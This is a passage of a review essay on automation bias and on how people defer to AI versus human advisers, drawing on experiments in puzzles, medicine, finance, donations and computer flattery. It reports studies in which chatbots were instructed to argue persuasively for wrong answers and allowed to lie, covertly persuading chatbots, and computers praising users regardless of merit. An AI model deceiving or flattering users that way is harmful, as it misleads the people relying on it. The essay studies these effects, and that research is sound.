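The accuracy scores are less encouraging. Everyone in this experiment answered one question without the chatbot, which gives a baseline for each group:

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

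Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles whether or not they had a chatbot. A wrong chatbot lowered scores by 11.7 points among people who got neither pay nor feedback and by 18.7 points among people who got both. The difference could be due to chance, since the baseline rests on a single question per person, but there is no sign that pay and feedback made a wrong chatbot less harmful.

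People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The experiments had no human source for comparison, so they show that people rely too much on AI, but not that they defer to it more than to other people.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can also protect themselves from error by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes them less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people rarely describe online, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.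 Participants could leave any question blank or say that they didn't know. This is how often they did so when they had no money at stake:

| Experiment | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: stored AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: as 1b, with new participants | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answer appears automatically | 35% | 1% |

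Across the last three experiments, people with no AI and no money at stake got 27.5 per cent of the questions right, while people with AI got 9.2 per cent. Some of the people with AI must have dropped a right answer, or stopped looking for one, because of it. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

When nothing is at stake, a wrong answer is no worse than a blank, so passing on the AI's answer is not obviously a mistake. In the last three experiments, the researchers therefore also paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and took 10 cents for each wrong one. In experiment 2, those who could consult the AI left only 2 per cent of the questions blank, compared with 21 per cent for those who could not. People with AI answered 17 per cent correctly and 81 per cent wrongly, so they lost about 6 cents a question, while people without it lost about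 1 cent. In the other two experiments, money raised the share of blanks among people with AI to 7 or 8 per cent, far below the 40 per cent or so among people without it. With the AI available, people who were offered money consulted it less and answered more accurately than those who were not.

Participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. The researchers also tried newer models, which often answered most of the six questions correctly, though all of them failed the hardest one. How much AI reduces "I don't know" responses when its answers are usually right remains untested. If the reduction is similar, it would often be an improvement, because people would be replacing "I don't know" with right answers.

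Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with older research on advice, in which people typically moved their estimates only about a third of the way towards an adviser's. That comparison can't show that people defer more to machines, because people in the older experiments usually had an estimate of their own to defend, whereas many of Marcoccia's participants had no idea what colour the uniform was.

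### When correcting the machine takes work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI and its risks, concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. One of its examples is an experiment with 2,784 people.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked each participant to check ten carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong and required some participants to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. Those participants corrected less and accepted more wrong figures than the others. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

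The best predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Researchers can't randomly assign attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of the difference.

The tendency to avoid extra work is probably not specific to AI. Beck and colleagues took their hypotheses from survey research, where reviewers tend to keep the codes already assigned to survey answers. The role of attitudes looks more specific to AI, though only a comparison of the same answers labeled as AI or human could confirm this.

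### Physicians and pathologists

Many of these participants came from online panels and had little reason to care about the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks suited to their expertise, while several of the nine tested online workers on subjects they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. This suggests that professionals doing their own work may be harder to mislead, though a count of 13 studies cannot settle the question.

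Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Out of 736 answers, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

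In 48 decisions the physician began with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. Nearly all of the 17 had judged that at least one source supported the model:

| | Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | Adopted the model's right answer after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a supporting source | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
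| Saw no supporting source | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Chanda and colleagues interpret this as a safety risk, because a citation that seems to support a wrong answer can make a physician less likely to reject it. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the citations at random, so physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Using citations as a guide was also reasonable, since the model was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most raters saw support in at least one source, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise.

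Pathologists sometimes estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests need a minimum share. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI was an image detector rather than a language model. With its estimates, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit.

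The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the threshold for one common test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, the AI was wrong and an expert who had been right alone became wrong too. In 29, the AI was right and an expert who had been wrong alone became right. The 38 changes from right to wrong were spread evenly between assessments with and without a time limit, but the experts' errors in them were larger with the time limit (27.8 points, compared with 19.4).

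Some of the 38 may have nothing to do with the AI. An expert who sees a sample close to the threshold may say 24 per cent one week and 26 the next, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. Even so, the final estimates followed the AI's closely enough to show that it influenced the experts. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44 and the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

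Both clinical experiments also tested only advice from machines. They show that professionals sometimes abandon a correct judgement for a machine's wrong answer, but not whether they would have rejected the same answer from a colleague.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The pathology rate of about 7 per cent looks reassuring beside the 80 per cent for the puzzles. But, like the older rates from the flight simulator and from medicine, the two are shares of different totals:

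| What the researchers counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave: person adopts a wrong answer | 79.8% | Questions on which she consulted the chatbot and it was wrong |
| Chanda and colleagues: physician gives up a right answer for a wrong one | 35% | Decisions in which she began right and the model was wrong |
| The same 17 cases | 2% | All decisions |
| Rosbach and colleagues: expert moves from right to wrong with the AI | 7% | All assisted assessments |

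The physicians' rate falls from 35 to 2 per cent when the total also includes decisions in which the model was right or the physician was wrong from the start. The puzzle experiment's result also shrinks when it is calculated over all questions. Wrong chatbot answers lowered people's accuracy by 14.3 points, and the chatbot was wrong on about half of the questions, so the net loss was about 7 per cent of all questions. This is about the same size as the pathology figure, even though the laboratory result sounds like near-total surrender and the pathology result sounds like a minor problem. The comparison is approximate because the pathology figure counts individual reversals rather than a net loss.

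The rates would not be a fair measure of how careful people are even if they were calculated from the same total. Suppose physicians give up a third of their right answers when a system contradicts them. If a new version of the system makes half as many mistakes, the share of all decisions it turns from right to wrong will also fall by about half, although the physicians are no more careful than before. The rates also depend on the difficulty of the task. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people find attractive, while a change in a pathologist's estimate was counted only if it crossed 25 per cent, so the estimate could move a long way without being counted.

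The rate over all decisions is the useful one for patients, together with the number of errors the system corrects. Testing whether professionals can recognise a bad answer requires the rate among cases where they were initially right and the system was wrong. That rate was 35 per cent for the dermatologists, but it is based on only 48 decisions.

### Explanations, disclaimers and training

An explanation can make a mistake more convincing instead of helping people spot it. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two medical studies from 2023. In one, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not remove the harm. In the other, explanations written by a language model contained a fair number of errors but still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments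 also came with explanations, and most people who saw those answers followed them.

Disclaimers are easy to add, but there is little evidence that they work. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end in plain or bold type, or not at all. Its position did not significantly affect how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But that measure is hard to take seriously, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as everyone else. Some participants said that the AI seemed more honest when it admitted it could be wrong, so a disclaimer could be counterproductive. The study is too small to establish this, however, and did not test whether anyone followed bad advice.

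Making people answer before they see the advice has better support. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that forced people to think, such as asking for a decision first, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked those designs least. Answering first doesn't always stop people from following wrong advice. The dermatologists all answered before seeing the model's answer and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. They might have given up more without that step, but Chanda and colleagues had no group that skipped it.

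Training does not always stop people from following wrong advice either. In a randomized trial in Pakistan, physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in some of the advice for one group, and that group made less accurate diagnoses than the group with sound advice. The trial could not show whether the training helped at all, because everyone in it had taken the course. In the older flight-simulator research, teaching students about automation bias reduced one kind of error without eliminating it.

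### Systems that sometimes abstain

A system could also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or a combination, and each condition needs its own treatment. A predictive model, again not a language model, estimated how likely each condition was.

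The researchers focused on predictions that were nearly all wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent of the time when they saw these predictions. A second group saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of each prediction. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI. The increase was greatest among those who had not used AI in their practice before. They may have taken the message as a hint that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

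In this illness, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one, so the gain in accuracy could come with serious harm to patients. The test conditions also favored the remedy, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A hospital system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would still show some of the wrong ones.

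When an AI sometimes abstains, this also changes how people treat the advice it does give. In Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on all of them or withheld advice on two. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who considered themselves experts, 53.3 per cent accepted that advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2 per cent if it had always advised. Among the others, the figures were 68.1 and 73.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

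Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of weighing advice that conflicts with their own view, and tire less when an AI interrupts them less often. All of the AI's advice was sound, so the experiment shows a way to reduce under-reliance among people who think they know better. If the less frequent advice were sometimes wrong, the same design could make those people easier to mislead.

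## 2024 to 2026: chatbots and people compared as advisers

Two papers from November 2026 compared AI and human advisers, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people followed an AI much more often than they followed other people. In the other, they thought much better of the AI's advice, but it did not detectably change what they did.

### Learning how far to trust a chatbot

For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock into it from a floating canoe. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its volume once it sinks. Only 19 per cent of students got this right in a trial run.

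In the first three experiments, students answered all 30 questions, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. Jones and colleagues gave the chatbot a side to argue each time, told it to be as persuasive as possible, and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one for each half of the time. In the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the right answer after every conversation, while others got no feedback. This is how often the chatbot won the student over in the fifth conversation:

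| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: an answer the student was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: an answer the student was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: a right answer the student was sure of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: a right answer the student was sure of | No | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, students followed the helpful chatbot more than the unhelpful one. Without it, they couldn't tell which one they had, and four consecutive wrong answers did not make a chatbot less persuasive. The unhelpful chatbot's lead in the last row (48 per cent against 38) could easily be chance, so it does not show that students preferred the worse adviser.

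The students in the first row had been close to guessing, so the 61 per cent who followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times did not necessarily trust it. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that someone would have switched anyway as (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the person's confidence in their first answer. Average confidence on these questions was 21 per cent, so about 40 per cent of students would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, average confidence was 95 per cent and the chance of switching was about 3 per cent. The 21 per cent who followed the unhelpful chatbot in that experiment were too few to rule out chance.

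In the third experiment, the chatbot was wrong in the last conversation even if it had been right in the first four, so the 67 per cent who were persuaded gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. They had reason to trust the helpful chatbot, because it had disagreed with them twice before and the feedback had shown both times that it was right. Feedback teaches people which adviser is usually right, but it also makes a reliable adviser's rare mistake more persuasive. Without feedback, the same chatbot persuaded only 38 per cent.

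Students without feedback had some ability to recognise bad arguments. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, students who disagreed with the chatbot adopted its answer 84 per cent of the time when it was true and 57 per cent of the time when it was false. But resisting a false answer did not make them warier of the chatbot later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

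Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers but were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Students who learned that the chatbot was repeatedly wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, although it was following instructions to mislead them.

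### People as advisers on the same questions

These three experiments had no human advisers, but the fourth did. Jones and colleagues ran it online with 263 people making the decisions. GPT-5 advised 140 of them, and other participants advised the remaining 123. Everyone got feedback.

The human advisers had no training and no special knowledge of the subjects. They had answered the same questions before learning which side to argue, and in 48 per cent of conversations they had to argue against their first answer. Like the AI, they had instructions to be persuasive, and nobody earned more for accurate answers.

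Over all five conversations, people ended up on the AI's side 83 per cent of the time and on the human adviser's side 65 per cent of the time. Those figures include conversations in which adviser and participant had agreed from the start. When they disagreed in the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, the AI won 83 per cent of the time and the human 50 per cent. In the last conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the results imply about 71 per cent for the AI and 48 per cent for people:

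| Last conversation | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser had been right four times out of four | 90% | 51% |
| Adviser had been right twice out of four | 55% | 45% |
| Adviser was now arguing for the right answer | 78% | 65% |
| Adviser was now arguing for the wrong answer | 63% | 33% |

People deferred to the AI more than to other people, by 13 points when the advice was right and by 30 points when it was wrong. The difference between the two gaps could be chance, but the 30-point gap is a bad sign in itself because it means people gave up more right answers on the AI's advice than on other people's.

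The first two rows also bear on the older idea that people punish machines for mistakes more than they punish other people. After two errors in four, the AI lost 35 points and human advisers lost 6, though the human advisers had little influence to lose. Dietvorst's work would predict a difference in this direction. But the AI had started so much higher that, even after its mistakes, it did at least as well as a person who had made none.

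Jones and colleagues offer two explanations for why a good record helped only the AI. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its past accuracy as a better guide to its next answer. Or the human advisers may have undermined their good record by explaining their answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. An adviser who turns out to be right after making such false statements may seem lucky rather than knowledgeable.

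### How much of the gap comes from the source

Most of the gap probably comes from what the advisers wrote rather than from what people believed about them. Jones and colleagues called both kinds "an advisor" and left people to guess which they had. Of those advised by the AI, 94 per cent guessed correctly. Of those advised by a person, 53 per cent thought they had talked to an AI. These people were persuaded at almost the same rate as those who correctly guessed that their adviser was human (51 and 47 per cent), although they should have been easier to persuade if people defer to AI because it is AI. With only 123 people, the margin of error on that comparison is about 18 points, so believing that the adviser is an AI could still have a moderate effect.

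People and the AI both took about half a minute to reply, but the AI's typical message was 237 characters long and the human's was 56. The AI used mathematics in 59 per cent of its conversations, compared with 13 per cent for people. The questions were about physics and probability, where a worked calculation is hard to rebut.

Human advisers also did not really argue for the side they had been given in about 9 per cent of their conversations, and when that happened in a disagreement they almost never won. Counting only those who did argue raises the human success rate to 54 per cent, so lack of effort explains only a little of the gap.

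The third experiment gives a rough idea of how persuasive an AI's claim is without arguments. Half of the students had no conversation and read only a one-line message in which "the LLM Assistant" stated the answer. The message persuaded 17 per cent of them, whereas conversations persuaded 42 per cent. About 3 per cent would have switched by chance, so some students deferred to a bare claim from an AI, but arguments had much more influence. The instructions called the assistant "experimental", which may have put some students off.

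*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that chatbots influenced people's choices more than human advisers did, even though the humans had a financial incentive. Participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The human advisers also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), so it is firmer evidence than the comparison with 123 people advised by a human.

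People try harder when they have an incentive, but they don't write faster or know more. Skilled advisers might do better, although Jones and colleagues cite research in which language models changed political opinions at least as effectively as political consultants and expert debaters.

Whether a chatbot's influence comes from its fluency or from the source matters for deference, though it hardly matters to someone worried about the influence itself, because real chatbots are fluent. If a person would have been just as convinced by the same paragraphs from a neighbour, she was persuaded by the text and treats the two sources alike. To separate the effects of fluency and source, researchers could have some human advisers send the AI's messages word for word, and vary what they tell recipients about the source. This would extend to conversations what Ruben and colleagues did with medical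 answers.

### A decision with no right answer

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people decided how much of a £97 prize to give to charity, a question with no right answer. Unlike Jones's advisers, the advisers in this experiment had no position to argue for. The AI and human advisers got almost the same neutral description of the decision, and each could recommend any amount or none. A third group of participants decided without advice.

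People rated the AI much higher than the human advisers for trustworthiness, for rationality, and for how convincing and how good the advice seemed. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the AI 5.64 for trustworthiness and the human advisers 4.35 (d = 0.92). For rationality, the scores were 5.82 and 4.45. The gap was smaller on the other measures, such as how much people thought the advice had changed their minds (d = 0.27). People also found the AI's advice closer to what they already thought.

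Donations averaged £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person, and £30.40 with no advice. All of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers calculated that the data are about five times as likely if AI and human advice had the same effect as if their effects differed, which is moderately good evidence that the effects were the same. The evidence that AI advice had no effect at all is weaker. The results are compatible with it having lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

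Maier and colleagues attribute the lack of difference to what the advisers recommended. The AI and human advisers suggested nearly the same amount on average, though only 64 per cent of the AI conversations and 33 per cent of the human ones included a suggested sum. But when the researchers put the decision to the same model directly, 20 times as a donor and as an adviser, it gave the full £97 to charity every time. In conversation, its suggestions were much closer to what its users had in mind.

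People in both groups had also stated a preference before the chat, and that first figure accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. If someone already plans to give £30, advice that £35 would be reasonable leaves little room for deference. In Jones's experiments, the adviser always contradicted the participant in the last conversation, so any deference could be seen. The two papers therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. If Maier's AI had argued for £97 and the human advisers for £36, equal donations would be good evidence that people ignore the difference in source. The experiment instead shows that a well-regarded adviser changes little when it mostly agrees with the person it advises.

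The type of question may matter too. PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* describes a study by Paolo Riva and colleagues in which people gave more weight to AI on questions of fact, the kind of question Jones asked about. Earlier results on moral and generous behaviour are mixed. Maier and colleagues cite one experiment in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI. They also cite an experiment on economic games in which human advice led to more generous behaviour than AI advice did.

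### When people no longer believe they are talking to a person

The researchers promised everyone in the donation experiment that there was no deception. Everyone advised by the AI believed they had talked to an AI, but only 64 per cent of those advised by a person believed they had talked to a person. Only 60 per cent of the human advisers believed they were advising a person.

Disbelief could have distorted the comparison in either direction, so Maier and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the people who believed their adviser was human. The AI's lead in trustworthiness remained, and donations still did not differ. Three smaller differences disappeared, including the finding that people thought the AI had changed their minds more. The check is reassuring, but the believers are not a random subset of the participants. A person may believe her adviser is human because the advice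 is short, careless or badly spelled, and she may rate it lower for the same reasons.

Jones's participants had even more trouble recognising people, though nobody had told them what to expect. By 2026, an anonymous text chat seems a poor way to give participants a human adviser, because many will suspect a machine whatever the researchers say. Researchers could instead use voice or video, or advisers the participants already know.

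AI may also compare much less well with an adviser people know. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes experiments on investment advice from a romantic partner, from an AI, or from a partner who had used an AI. People were about equally likely to follow the partner with or without AI help, and less likely to follow the AI alone. The results of Jones and of Maier show that AI does well against a stranger on an online panel, but that is an easy comparison because the stranger has neither expertise nor a relationship to draw on.

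### Preferring people and following both

Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, compared whom people want advice from with whose advice they use. In their first two experiments, with 138 and 578 people (Musso and Kappes, 2023), participants stated which kind of adviser they preferred, then played an investment game for real rewards with advice from either an AI or a person. The game lasted 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. Participants slightly preferred people as advisers but used both kinds of advice equally.

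The full series, published in 2026 in the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, had more than 1,250 participants. According to Ракурс's *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей*, a Ukrainian news report, people made an initial investment decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change their decision, with real money at stake. Most said they disliked AI and preferred human advisers, but AI and human advisers changed their decisions by the same amount.

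The researchers compare this to learning. Someone may prefer watching a video to reading a text and still remember more from the text. Similarly, a person may dislike AI as a source of advice but still judge a specific recommendation from it to be useful.

Random assignment limits how far this result applies, because outside an experiment people choose whom to ask, and someone who dislikes AI may never see its advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) separates choosing an adviser from responding to the advice. In three experiments with 1,176 people and real payments, participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional, failing to foresee which advice they would like better.

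People who prefer human advisers may still not consult them. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that people rate human financial advisers as more competent, but that embarrassment can stop them from confiding in one. For example, someone ashamed of her credit card debt may ask a chatbot even though she thinks a human adviser would give better advice.

### Judging advice and acting on it

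In several other studies, people who only had to judge advice favoured the human source. In a study of 3,600 Americans, participants preferred human analysts' forecasts for the American stock market to an AI's (University of Auckland, *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?*, 2024). On moral questions, people favoured human advisers even when the AI gave identical advice (Shryock, *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, 2025). However, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) conclude in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people do use moral advice from AI.

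People are sometimes harder on AI when they rate it than when they have to act, and sometimes the reverse. In the donation experiment, the ratings heavily favoured the AI but the behaviour did not. The pooled analysis by Qin, Lu and colleagues also found that AI did better in measures of attitude than in measures of behaviour.

The timing of the question seems to explain more of the pattern. Kappes and colleagues asked people about AI before they had received any advice, so the answers reflected what they thought of AI in general. Maier and colleagues asked after a conversation, when people could judge several hundred words of fluent and attentive text. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* supports this explanation, since its participants chose the professional before seeing any recommendations but were more satisfied with ChatGPT's afterwards. The paper attributes the change to uncertainty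 about what AI can do, which goes away when people see the advice. But the recommendations in those experiments came from different sources and may have differed in quality, so people may have preferred the better advice.

The claim that dislike makes no difference to influence is less certain than the claim that the two advisers had equal influence on average. Musso and Kappes found some sign that people with strong preferences weighed the advice differently. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a study in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with a more positive view of AI performed worse when guided by an AI, but not when guided by a person. In Beck's experiment on checking carbon figures, sceptics likewise caught more of the AI's errors. If enthusiasts follow AI more than they follow people and sceptics follow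 it less, the average can show no difference.

A student dissertation by Roberts provides a little evidence against equal influence. It used the judge-adviser procedure with 384 people making investment decisions, and they favoured advice that supposedly came from a person. One dissertation should not outweigh a published series more than three times its size, but the different results suggest equal influence may depend on details such as how researchers describe the human adviser.

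### Confidence inferred from speed and ease

Advisers seldom say how sure they are, so people have to infer it. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming propose that people judge an adviser's confidence by how quickly and easily the adviser answers. This is often sensible between people, since a colleague who answers at once is more likely to know than one who hesitates and corrects herself. But a chatbot can produce a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so the same habit would lead people to see confidence, and perhaps knowledge, where there is none.

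This would help explain why the AI in Jones's fourth experiment was so persuasive in the first conversation, before anyone could know how accurate it was. Its text appeared at about 120 milliseconds per character, compared with 570 for the human advisers. Himmelstein and Budescu had already found that forecasts moved people more when the adviser was more confident. It would also explain why people without feedback kept following a chatbot that was always wrong, since it wrote just as fluently in the fifth conversation as in the first.

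But in Jones's experiment, the faster replies were also longer and better argued, so the result is consistent with the proposal but doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Showing people the same message at two different speeds would be a cleaner test. If the proposal is right, a chatbot should have less influence when it gives the same advice more slowly, and a human adviser who pastes in a prepared answer should gain the same advantage as the chatbot.

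### Trust displaced from people to AI

Another proposal is that people turn to AI because they distrust other people. Someone who expects an adviser to be selfish, biased or judgemental may think a machine has no motive to mislead her. On this view, deference to AI would grow if people came to trust one another less, even if the machines stayed the same.

The direct evidence is weak because it comes from a study of 55 students. If a sample of that size shows a correlation of 0.30, for example, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.52. Even a firm correlation would not show whether distrust of others leads people to rely on AI or the reverse, because people who rely on AI may have fewer occasions to learn that others can be trusted.

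The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues gives the idea some indirect support. Their chatbot remained just as influential when participants heard that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. People seem to be less wary of a salesman's chatbot than they would be of the salesman. But a blunt enough warning can make them wary. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a chatbot's influence fell by about half when people were shown its instructions to persuade them covertly.

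The donation experiment is slight evidence against the idea that suspicion of other people drove the AI's higher ratings. If it had, participants should have found the human advisers more manipulative, but they gave both kinds of adviser low scores for manipulation, and the small difference could be chance. The human advisers scored much further below the AI on rationality and quality of advice, which suggests that people found them less useful rather than less honest. But the human advisers were strangers with nothing to gain, so participants had little reason to suspect them. Maier and colleagues also measured participants' general mistrust before the chat and have published their data, so other researchers could check whether the most mistrustful people favoured the AI most.

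## 1997 to 2026: flattery between people and machines

People sometimes agree with or praise an adviser for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An employee may call her manager's plan excellent because she wants a promotion, and the manager may come to trust her judgement because she often agrees with him. Researchers have studied both sides of this exchange by replacing one of the people with a computer.

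### Politeness to computers

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, thought that people treat computers much as they treat each other. As an example, Reeves and Nass (1996) suggest that if one of them phoned a reader to ask how she liked their book, she would probably say it was fine, but she might be less generous if someone else phoned.

In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney tested whether people show computers the same courtesy they show each other. In each of two studies, 30 people took a lesson and a test on a computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. They rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one elsewhere, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it the highest ratings, whether it used text or a voice.

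This is courtesy rather than deference. Everyone had received the same self-praise from the computer, so if they had believed that praise, their ratings would not have depended on where they gave them.

Each group had only ten people, and the difference did not appear when Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text version with 132 people. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) The average rating was 5.7 whether people gave it on the same computer or a different one. In the original, the averages were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. Heyselaar suspects that people in the 1990s responded socially to computers because the experience was new. This fits with a preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, which reports that adults under 30 no longer treat computers socially while those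 aged 43 to 51 still do. But Heyselaar also points out that people may now assume all computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines. Both averages are close to the polite 5.6 in the original study.

Neither version used the word "I" in its on-screen text, so people might still be polite to a chatbot that talks like a person.

### Praise from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, studied computers' flattery of people. Their 41 participants worked on a task with a computer and received supposedly sincere praise, praise they knew was unrelated to their work, or generic feedback. Compared with generic feedback, the unrelated praise made people feel better, think they had performed better, and regard the computer more warmly. It worked about as well as the supposedly sincere praise.

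The experiment had about 14 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of praise. It also had no human flatterer, so Fogg and Nass relied on earlier psychological research to conclude that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from people. Oddly, people thought better of their own performance even after praise they knew to be meaningless. They had no reason to think the praise reflected how well they had done, so something other than deference must have caused the effect.

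### Which motives carry over to machines

Someone who goes along with a manager's claim may think the manager knows more, but may also want a favour or fear giving offence. Only the first motive produces epistemic deference. The other two can make her say she agrees while privately disagreeing. An ordinary chatbot has no promotions to give, so people should rarely agree with it in the hope of a favour. It is less clear whether they fear its disapproval.

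In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) measured this fear in people receiving emotional support. In one experiment, 1,099 people imagined arriving late for work and heard a recording of a rude supervisor. Each then wrote about it to a supporter they believed was a coworker, a stranger on a support hotline or an AI, and everyone heard the same comforting reply. On a scale from 1 to 5, their fear that the supporter would think badly of them averaged 3.21 for the coworker, 3.12 for the stranger and 2.80 for the AI.

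The AI label reduced the fear but did not remove it. The data are from 2021, before ChatGPT, but Raveendhran and Foulk found the same difference in 2023 when people discussed their own bad experiences with a real person or a real chatbot.

People also make less effort to please a machine than a person, even when the machine seems to have power over them. In Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, 40 students had a mock job interview with a distorted recorded voice, which the researchers described as either a person's or a computer's. Students smiled on 13 per cent of the questions when they thought the interviewer was human and on 8 per cent when they thought it was a computer. They filled silences on 47 per cent of the questions with the supposed human and on 28 per cent with the supposed computer.

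Neither paper measured whether anyone accepted a claim. But if people worry less about offending a machine than a person, they should contradict the machine more readily, and their agreement with it is more likely to be sincere. Experiments that compare deference to people and machines should collect answers in private, because otherwise researchers could mistake politeness towards a human adviser for belief.

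### How often AI takes the user's side

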